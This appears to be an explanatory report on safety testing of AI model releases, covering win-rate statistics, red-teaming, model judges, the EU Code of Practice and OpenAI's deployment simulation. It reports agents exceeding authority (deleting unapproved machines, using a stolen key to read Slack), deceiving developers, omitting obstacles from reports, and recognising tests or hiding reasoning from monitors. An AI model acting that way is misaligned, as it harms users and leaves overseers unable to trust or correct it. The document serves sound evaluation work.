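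Changes can also combine badly, as they may have in GPT-4o. Suppose one change makes an agent more persistent and another lets it use more of the user's apps. With only the first change, an agent that lacks a permission tries again, and with only the second, it asks for help. With both, it may get around the missing permission by going through a different app. Ten changes form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so engineers can't test every combination.

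An update reaches everyone at about the same time, and every copy of the model has the same faults. On a service that produces 100 million replies a day, a rise in dangerous replies from 10 to 20 per million means 1,000 more a day. Staged release helps only with faults that show up during the early stages.

People also arrange their work around the current version's behavior. If an agent has always asked before deleting files, its users stop checking its deletions themselves. A candidate that asks less often could make fewer mistakes and still do more damage, because users no longer catch them. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI moved the rules on when to ask for confirmation into the model's standing instructions, where the company can change them quickly and developers can set their own. This makes problems easier to fix, but it also means that behavior people rely on can change without a new model.

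Small updates carry these risks too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a system card for an October update to two models that were then about two weeks old. It covers jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), mental health, invented facts and obeying restrictions.

### Why a win rate can't detect rare harm

Suppose raters read 1,000 of the candidate's replies and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful replies is *h* and the replies are independent, the chance of a clean sample of size *n* is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on *h* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

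$$(1-h)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 1,000 sampled replies is harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful replies is about 0.3%, or one in 333. Statisticians call this calculation, three divided by the number of replies, the rule of three. A single harmful reply in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

| Replies checked, none harmful | Upper limit on the harm rate | Harmful replies a day at that limit, out of 100 million |
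| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

At the £2.25 per comparison that Petrova and colleagues paid, the third row would cost £225,000 for each candidate.

Violation rates are often well below what a sample of 1,000 replies can detect. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, even without external filters. That leaves 466 violations per million outputs. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 replies would contain no violations 63% of the time. If the next version doubled the rate, the sample would still contain none 39% of the time.

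The win rate is even less sensitive. If the next version matched GPT-5.4 in everything except the doubled rate of harassing replies, and raters voted against every additional one, its win rate would be 49.977%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the company would need about 36 million comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this drop below 50%.

Raters may not vote against a harmful reply. If a user asks for help with a fake invoice, the version that writes a convincing one is more helpful than the version that refuses. A panel that judges only helpfulness would therefore favor a new version that has lost the safeguard against such requests.

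### Tests built to find harm

A company can detect a rise in violations with fewer replies if it gives both versions inputs that are likely to cause them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 466 to 932 violations per million in ordinary traffic, it needs about 50,000 replies from each version. If the rate on risky prompts doubles from 5% to 10%, about 430 replies from each are enough.

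Using the same prompts for both versions makes the test more sensitive still. Suppose each version answers 2,000 risky prompts. Both reply harmfully to 60 of them, only the candidate to 70, and only the current version to 40. The candidate's harm rate is 6.5% and the current version's is 5%. The 60 shared failures reveal nothing about which version is worse, so the analyst uses only the other 110:

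$$z = \frac{70 - 40}{\sqrt{70 + 40}} \approx 2.9$$

This is well above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the company had used a different set of 2,000 prompts for each version, the same harm rates would have given a value of only about 2.0.

The choice of risky prompts can favour one version over the other. OpenAI built one of its main test sets from cases that its existing models still handled poorly. This keeps the test difficult but concentrates it on the old models' weaknesses, so a candidate with a new weakness elsewhere could score well. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI therefore added an automated check on replies to ordinary past conversations, mainly to look for large regressions. It also used simulated users who put pressure on the model in long conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, because some problems emerge only after many turns.

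Red-teamers try to provoke harm with inputs that no sample of normal use would contain. Attackers don't pick prompts at random, so a failure rate of one in a million offers little protection if an attacker can find the prompt that fails and send it repeatedly. For the same reason, one successful attack matters more than many failed attempts.

Developers can save successful attacks and try them on each new version. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Reusing old attacks shows whether earlier vulnerabilities are still fixed, but it makes the new version look safer than it is, because testers developed those attacks on earlier models. Testers also need time to find new attacks on the new version. For a fair comparison, they should spend equal time on both versions without knowing which is which.

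Such tests are also less informative when the model has been trained on similar data. Prompt injection hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads. GPT-5.4 resisted it better than its predecessor when the attack came through email, but slightly worse when it came through another kind of tool. OpenAI cautions that both tests used data from the same collection as the training data, so the results don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

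Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, describes testing a model with and without its safeguards in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on October 26. With the surrounding filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this, and by early November OpenAI had supplied updated versions, including one that refused every request on the test. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

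Every variant with full safeguards refused throughout, so a test of the complete product would have found nothing wrong. But the candidate had lost a layer of protection, and users would have depended entirely on the filters. A gate that tests the model and the filters separately can catch this kind of regression before the filters fail too.

### A floor as well as a comparison

A relative safety test limits how much worse than the current version a candidate may be. An absolute test sets a floor, a minimum level of safety that applies whatever the current version does. If *h* is the harm rate on a fixed set of risky inputs, *m* the largest acceptable increase and *H* the highest acceptable rate, the candidate has to meet both conditions:

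$$h_{\text{candidate}} - h_{\text{current}} \le m \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_{\text{candidate}} \le H$$

As with win rates, the company should apply each limit to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. The table leaves out that uncertainty and assumes *m* is one percentage point and *H* is 3%.

| Current version | Candidate | Relative test | Floor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
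| 1% | 1.5% | Pass | Pass | Release |
| 1% | 2.5% | Fail | Pass | Hold |
| 6% | 5% | Pass | Fail | Hold |
| 6% | 8% | Fail | Fail | Hold |

The third row is difficult because holding back the candidate leaves users with a slightly worse version. The company shouldn't treat the current version as safe just because it is in use. It could add filters, switch off the riskiest features or return to an older version. It might also release the candidate as a stopgap while engineers work on something better.

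Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. On a jailbreak test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant but better than the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant. Some of the apparent errors came from the software that graded the answers. The rest looked like a real regression on requests for help with illicit activity, which OpenAI said it would investigate for future updates. A rule against any loss would have blocked the release if the comparison was with GPT-5.1 Instant, but not if it was with the October version.

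Some tests now take place before even a company's own staff can use a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a blocking alignment evaluation at this stage, which checks whether the model pursues the goals people give it and respects their limits. Testing this early makes sense for agents, because an agent with access to a company's computers can do damage long before a public launch.

### The model OpenAI withheld

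OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks a model carries out without human help.

The problem with Astra 6.1 was its alignment results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and the company had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

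The two faults are worse together. An agent that exceeds its authority but reports everything gives its user a chance to object or repair the damage. If it also omits things from its report, the user may never learn what it did.

OpenAI had already recorded milder examples with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking and began deleting work on them. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

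Alignment tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but a preference test might have favoured it. Suppose two versions of an agent are each asked to update a customer's record but lack permission. One stops and explains the problem, while the other finds a colleague's login, makes the change and writes "Done". A rater who sees only the final messages will probably prefer the second version. To judge the two properly, the rater needs a log of what each version did and a list of what the user had allowed.

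The decision was commercially awkward because it came the day before the company's annual developer event, and Jackson notes that some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models. The reports give no scores, sample sizes or pass mark. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supports the decision but points out that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

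### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test, "Blocker Deception", that covers one of the same two faults, the fault in how a model reports obstacles in its work.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the card's main findings. Both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agentic work, so OpenAI apparently avoided making them much worse at staying within scope. Both were worse at honest reporting, and were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak. It adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, but Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem.

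So one regression in reporting helped to stop a release in September, but another didn't stop one in November. The second may have been much smaller, or less serious because it came without a matching loss on scope. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 stayed within the limit that GPT-6.1 had exceeded or whether OpenAI had changed the limit.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This can distort a comparison between versions. Suppose the current version and the candidate both misbehave in 5% of situations that they take to be real and never in situations that they recognise as tests. If the current version recognises 80% of tests and the candidate recognises 90%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 1% and 0.5%. The candidate appears twice as safe, although users would see no difference.

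Mowshowitz goes further and argues that similar scores probably mean the newer model is less safe, because newer models are better at spotting tests. That is plausible, but a model can misbehave in a test it has recognised, so awareness doesn't always hide a fault. The company can at least make test environments more realistic and report results separately for cases in which the model showed signs of suspecting a test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI made a related concession, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

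### Who has the power to say no

A blocking test needs someone with the authority to enforce it, preferably someone who didn't build the model. In 2024, Google DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviewed a model's test results before launch and made the release decision. Some of the council's evidence came from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team designed and ran. The developers received only general findings, so that they couldn't train the model to pass.

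The company's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework spread the responsibility more widely. If a model approached a dangerous level of capability, the plan for dealing with it would go to bodies such as that council, a separate council for the safety of highly advanced AI, or a compliance council at Google.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews severe risks and makes recommendations, but it can't stop a launch alone. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

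An internal council is useful because it takes the release decision away from engineers who are enthusiastic about their own work. It is less useful when the whole company is under pressure, since its members work for the company and often own shares in it. Publishing the pass marks before testing would help, as would requiring a written reason and a named approver for any exception.

### The EU's "safe reference model"

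The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets detailed rules for comparing a new model with an old one. It is part of a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

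Companies that sign commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to lighter tests at chosen points in its development and use. They don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. For some duties, they can also rely on a comparison with a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions.

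| Condition for the reference model | What it means for a release gate |
| --- | --- |
| It has passed the full assessment with its risks judged acceptable, or it was on the market before the Code's publication | Being the current version is not enough for newer models, though older ones get in without the assessment |
| The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards | A company can normally use its own models but not a competitor's closed one |
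| There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable | New evidence can disqualify a model that once passed |

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own to count as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk.

| Condition for the new model | What it means for a release gate |
| --- | --- |
| The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about | Giving a chatbot control of a computer would probably fail |
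| It scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks of dangerous ability, apart from negligible differences | A clear gain in knowledge useful for weapons would fail, however much users like the model |
| No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk, and there is no other reason to think it has risen | A greater tendency to exceed its authority would fail |

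Suppose a reference model scores 30% on a virology benchmark, with a margin of error of one point. A cheaper candidate could meet the second condition with a score of 30.5%, but not with 38%. The comparison therefore suits minor updates and smaller models better than major upgrades, which are usually meant to be more capable. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have failed the third condition on loss of control, because OpenAI knew that the model exceeded its authority more than earlier models did.

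If a model qualifies on one risk, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies on every identified risk, the company can also skip the usual six-monthly update to its report. Companies therefore have a reason to interpret the conditions generously.

The Code also requires a company to show that an evaluation's result reflects the model and not a fault in the test. Where people label the outputs, it gives blinding and publishing how closely raters agree as examples of how to avoid bias. Both practices come from ordinary side-by-side testing and are just as useful when raters decide whether a reply is dangerous.

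In late 2026, the Code is still voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. The Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and under its timetable the Commission could begin enforcing them, with fines, a year later. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this in another way.

### When the reference is itself unsafe

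Comparing a candidate with an earlier model works badly when the earlier model was never safe. A candidate with the same fault passes and, after release, becomes the next reference. Checks for cumulative drift wouldn't catch this, because the fault can persist without any version getting worse.

The safety of a reference version can itself be uncertain, as it is for GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model respected restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the day of the GPT-6.1 announcement, the British government's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some of these attacks, Jackson reports, the model created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews,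 and put malicious code into shared software projects.

The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the result concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's tests and the institute's probably measured different things, so both could be right. A candidate that matched GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests could still show the same weakness in the institute's.

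This makes it less reassuring that GPT-6.2 was described as "similar to GPT-6 Astra". It also means that when the company withheld GPT-6.1, users still had a model with known problems. Under the EU Code, findings like the institute's could disqualify a reference model. But the company would then have up to six months to find another one or carry out the duties it had skipped, and by then it may have released several more versions.

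The other major criticism is that companies judge themselves. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI's decision was "great news" but that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He wants independent oversight. Jackson agrees that OpenAI probably made the right decision but objects to leaving that decision to OpenAI, because every developer gains from having the best model on the market and a competitor may be less careful.

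Letting a developer judge its own model is a problem even when everyone is honest. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than GPT-5's on two groups of tests. After inspecting individual cases, it concluded that much of the apparent regression probably came from faulty grading, and it decided to drop both groups from future system cards until it had improved them. The explanation is detailed and may well be correct, but when a developer can declare a failed test faulty, an outsider should check the cases, and the old test should run alongside the new one for a while.

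Similarly, Barez warns that training a model to do better on the test that revealed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the fault, and asks for evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. This warning applies to OpenAI's plan to build later GPT-6 models from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, and to the variant of GPT-6.2 that refused every request after SecureBio's complaint. A set of requests that OpenAI had never seen would test that repair better than the original set.

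Baronchelli adds that testing one agent at a time can't always predict how a group will behave, because the number of agents can change the outcome. A candidate could pass every test on its own and still cause trouble when hundreds of copies work together. For products that use such groups, the gate should compare a team of agents running the new version with a team running the old one on the same tasks.

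Independent oversight also has drawbacks. Outside testers need early access to valuable models, and a slow review would delay updates that fix dangerous faults. Barez is concerned that companies could capture the process for their own benefit. Companies could reasonably approve minor updates under published limits, while an outside body checks a random sample of those decisions and reviews every major release before launch. The outside body would also need the power to delay a launch. The British institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks after OpenAI had released the system card, when the model was already in use.

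## Where automated judges replace raters, and where they cannot

Some outputs take a long time to compare. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI models' work with a human expert's on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The professionals compared each model's work nine times per task, or 1,980 times in total, and the average comparison took more than an hour. A company that tested a new version this way every month would need about 11 full-time experts.

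Many developers therefore use a model judge, a language model that replaces the rater. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists prices for 21 such judges, from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens (word fragments) that the judge reads. The estimates below use a mid-priced judge, at $2.50 per million tokens, that reads every pair in both orders. They assume 3,000 tokens per chat comparison and 200,000 per comparison of professional work, and leave out the small cost of the tokens the judge writes.

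| Round | People | Model judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 chat comparisons | About £2,250, at the price Petrova and colleagues paid | About $15 |
| 1,980 comparisons of professional work | About $83,000 and 2,000 hours | About $2,000 |

The $83,000 estimate is based on a rate of $42 an hour, the average implied by the median wages Patwardhan and colleagues used to value the tasks. Experienced professionals would probably charge more.

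### How a model judge compares two versions

The judge receives the user's request, two replies labelled A and B, and instructions much like a rater's. It writes a verdict for each pair, and software computes a win rate from the verdicts.

The best-known fault of model judges is a tendency to favor the answer shown in one position, often the first. Norman and colleagues measured this by showing each pair of answers in both orders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position preference, while Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also the most consistent judge when the researchers repeated the same test, so a company that checked only for consistency would have rated it highly.

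*DIAL* (2026) describes how the Bradley-Terry model can include the order of the replies. If δ is the advantage of being shown first, then

$$P(A \text{ wins when shown first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \delta)}}$$

A position bias of δ = 0.81 gives the first of two equally good replies a 69% chance of winning. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, the two results average to the correct 50%. But a candidate that would win 55% of comparisons without the bias would average about 54%, so a strong position bias still hides a little of the difference.

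If a judge changes its verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped, Commey recommends treating the pair as a tie or sending it to a person. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human preferences, the median judge in Norman and colleagues' study changed its verdict on 9% of pairs. The figure was 17% on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder and one answer is objectively correct. Judges may reverse their verdicts even more often when comparing successive versions of a product, because the replies are often close in quality.

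Judges also have a reputation for preferring long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, a big change from studies in 2023. They tested only one set of instructions, though, and the result is a little odd, because even a fair judge should slightly favour longer answers, which are sometimes better. A company should still test its own judge with padded replies. Commey suggests cutting the longer reply to 120% of the shorter one's length, but in a release gate this could remove the steps or errors that distinguish the candidate.

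A judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure because a model's own text may simply be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour any text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. This matters for a release gate because the judge often comes from the same family as the versions it compares. If the current version acts as judge, a candidate could lose because its style is unfamiliar. The GPT-5 grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed less with experts when grading strong OpenAI models than when grading other companies' models.

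### Agreement with people, and between people

A judge can't be expected to agree with raters more than raters agree with each other, so assessing a judge requires both rates of agreement. Besides *GDPval*, two 2026 studies report both for the same kind of work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* covers answers to business questions, and *MKA* covers agents' work on professional tasks.

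| Study | What the judge and people decided | Judge with people | People with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two pieces of work is better | 66% | 71% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | A score, where agreement means within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *MKA* | Whether the work meets one specific criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |

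The judge came closest to the human level in *MKA*, but even there it disagreed with people on 3.8% of criteria, while people disagreed with each other on only 0.2%. In the other two studies, people disagreed with each other almost as often as the judge disagreed with them. The business judge was also 6.4 points more lenient than people. Leniency matters less in a comparison, where it helps both versions, but it could let a bad candidate pass a minimum standard.

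High agreement can also depend on which pairs the researchers count. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched human preferences 79 to 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it, because with their chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, and the kappa apparently includes them. The judges were therefore probably poor at recognising ties, which are common in release-gate comparisons.

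Random disagreement does less damage than it seems. Suppose there are no ties, raters would give the candidate a win rate *w*, and the judge matches them with probability *a*, whichever version they prefer. The judge's win rate is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If an automated judge's verdict matches the true preference 66% of the time (*a* = 66%), a true win rate of 55% appears as 51.6%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about ten times as many comparisons as an error-free judge would need, which is affordable at the price of automated judging. More comparisons don't help if the judge's errors favour one version.

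An automated judge can hide a regression by accepting wrong answers. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* tested fourteen models as judges of feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Suppose the current version is right 90% of the time and the candidate 80%. A judge that accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones would pass 93.9% of the current version's answers and 91.8% of the candidate's, so a ten-point drop in accuracy would appear as a drop of about two points.

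A judge's performance on one kind of task is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench. The best judges can be very accurate when there is a right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct answer on 95.6% of JudgeBench pairs.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Model judges can also count how often a candidate misbehaves, which requires far more replies than people could read. OpenAI announced its method for this, deployment simulation, in June 2026, and Williams and colleagues describe its four steps.

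1. Replay a sample of recent conversations, with the candidate writing the next reply in a copy of the live environment.
2. Have automated auditors search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
3. Fix the list of behaviours and a grading prompt for each, then count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
4. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

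The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. After the release, it improved the simulation and revised the forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. Some forecasts were very accurate and others were badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
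| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The first row is the best argument for the method, because OpenAI could have known before release that the new model would misreport its tools about three times as often. The emotional reliance forecast missed a large rise. The simulation generates only one reply per conversation, so it may miss behaviour that builds up over several exchanges between the user and the new model. However, OpenAI's early trials with several turns brought no clear improvement.

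OpenAI reports that the simulation's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5 across releases. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right in seven. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction.

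For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each behaviour would stay at GPT-5.2's rate was, on average, at least as accurate as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, but for only three of the nine that didn't. The method is still worth using because a release gate exists to catch changes, but a small predicted change shouldn't decide a launch.

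The automated auditors would have detected models using the browser as a calculator, a misbehaviour that began with GPT-5.1. OpenAI knew of no other new misbehaviour in these releases, so it is unknown how many others the auditors would catch.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of live conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all conventional tests as tests. Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The method still works to some extent with WildChat, though the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

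### GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks

Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send requests. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, carry out the final turn. A monitoring model then rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

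Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The difference is about 3.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra still did some worrying things. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

There are two reasons to doubt the size of the improvement. First, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI found a similar drop, 57%, after removing every task where either model mentioned a test, but a model can treat a task as a possible test without mentioning it. Second, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.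 Some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detected.

The method has had one success with agents. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported that a simulation had predicted more severity 3 actions than with GPT-5.5, and that monitoring during internal use found increases of similar size. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ordinary chats because it had changed the simulation since making them. To check its forecasts, a company has to keep an old copy of the method running.

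People can check the 34 flags in a few days, but not what the monitor missed. If they read 1,000 unflagged tasks and found nothing serious, the rule of three means the true rate of serious cases among unflagged tasks could still be as high as 0.3%. That would be about 160 missed cases, nearly five times the number of flags.

### When raters can't check the work

Human judgement is limited too, because raters who can't tell whether an answer is right may reward the one that looks right. Training on their preferences then teaches the model to write answers that look right. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model's answers more convincing to people with only a few minutes to check them, but no more correct.

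Experts with plenty of time do better, but they are far from reliable. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, those experts preferred the model's work in 23% of the new ratings. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in German tax law all agreed on only three of 20 statements. The automated grader matched their combined judgement well, but the average judgement of people who disagree this much is a weak standard to test it against.

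Appearance can influence experts too. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 instructions that dealt mostly with formatting, such as turning each page into an image and inspecting it, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also told it to check its work for correctness, and a readable document is a real improvement. Still, an update that only tidied the layout might gain several points without improving the calculations.

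Raters seem to agree more when asked narrower questions. People in *MKA* agreed almost perfectly on whether work met a given criterion, far more than *GDPval*'s experts agreed on which piece of work was better. But someone has to choose the criteria. In the business study, experts who wrote marking schemes for the same question used 10.7 criteria on average, and two experts' lists typically differed in length by 3.6. For a release gate, the company can at least use the same list for both versions.

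Tools can do some of the checking. A rater who compares two spreadsheets could have software recalculate the totals, and a rater who compares two programs could run them. A model can also list possible errors for the rater to verify, but raters may trust the list too much, and the model may miss the same kinds of errors that the candidate makes. It would be safer for raters to record a verdict before they see the list, then say whether it changed their minds.

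A company can test such remedies before relying on them. It could plant known errors in 100 pieces of work, then have one group of raters check them alone, another with tools and a third with a model's help. Comparing the share of planted errors each group finds, and its number of false alarms, would show whether the help is worth its cost. Planted errors are probably easier to find than those a model makes itself, so the test would somewhat overstate how well the raters catch real errors.

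### Combining people and judges

The simplest way to combine an automated judge with human raters is to send the raters the pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the order of the two outputs is reversed. If the judge compares 5,000 pairs and its verdict changes on 17% of them, raters receive 850 pairs. Raters then spend their time on hard cases, but they never see any pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong. They therefore also need a random sample of the pairs on which the verdict stayed the same.

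A random sample of all the pairs can correct the judge's win rate as well:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = J_{\text{all}} + (H_{\text{sample}} - J_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose the automated judge gives the candidate a 56% win rate on 10,000 pairs. On a random 500 of those pairs, the judge gives it 57% and human raters give it 52%. The judge overstates the win rate by five points on this sample, so subtracting five points from 56% gives a corrected rate of 51%.

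This improves on using the 500 human verdicts alone only if the judge agrees with the raters often enough. With no ties and a win rate near 50%, the variance per pair is about 0.25 for raters alone, while for the correction it roughly equals the share of pairs on which the judge and the rater disagree. At 85% agreement, the 500 ratings give the same precision as about 830 ratings without a judge. At 66%, as in *GDPval*, they are equivalent to only about 370, and the company would do better to ignore the judge. The break-even point is 75%, though an analyst can give a weaker judge less weight and still gain a little. In a more elaborate approach, *DIAL* first removes the effect of order from several judges, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align them with people's preferences.

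The correction goes out of date because providers can change a hosted model without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues warn, and because a new candidate may have a style that is unfamiliar to the judge. The company should keep a set of pairs with human verdicts, run the judge on it before each round, and add newly rated pairs after each release. Using a different judge from the one that scored replies in training also helps, since Meta's version 12 had learned to produce replies that its reward model scored highly.

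### Should a human round stay compulsory?

The main argument for a compulsory human round is that only people can show whether the judge still agrees with people. If a company stops collecting human verdicts, its judge and its models can drift away from human preferences together while every win rate still looks good. Patwardhan and colleagues, who had good reason to want a cheaper method, still recommend expert comparison and don't consider their automated grader a full substitute.

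The case against requiring human raters is strongest for small updates. A round of 1,000 comparisons will usually miss a two-point difference, and raters can favour a flattering model just as an automated judge can. Waiting for raters to compare the versions' prose also delays repairs, and if an update fixes a security fault, each day of delay leaves users worse off.

A sensible rule would require a full round of human evaluation for major releases, and whenever the company changes its automated judge or enters a new field such as medicine. Minor updates could be released based on the judge's verdict, with raters checking perhaps 200 random pairs each time. After ten updates, the company would have 2,000 human verdicts to compare with the judge's. Every release would have to pass tests for dangerous behaviour.

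Side-by-side comparison may be the wrong kind of human check for long-running agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company gave to a limited number of its staff, who saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of the agent's whole course of work before restoring limited access. Raters who compared two final answers might have missed the same failures, so the compulsory human stage for such agents should include a period of supervised use.
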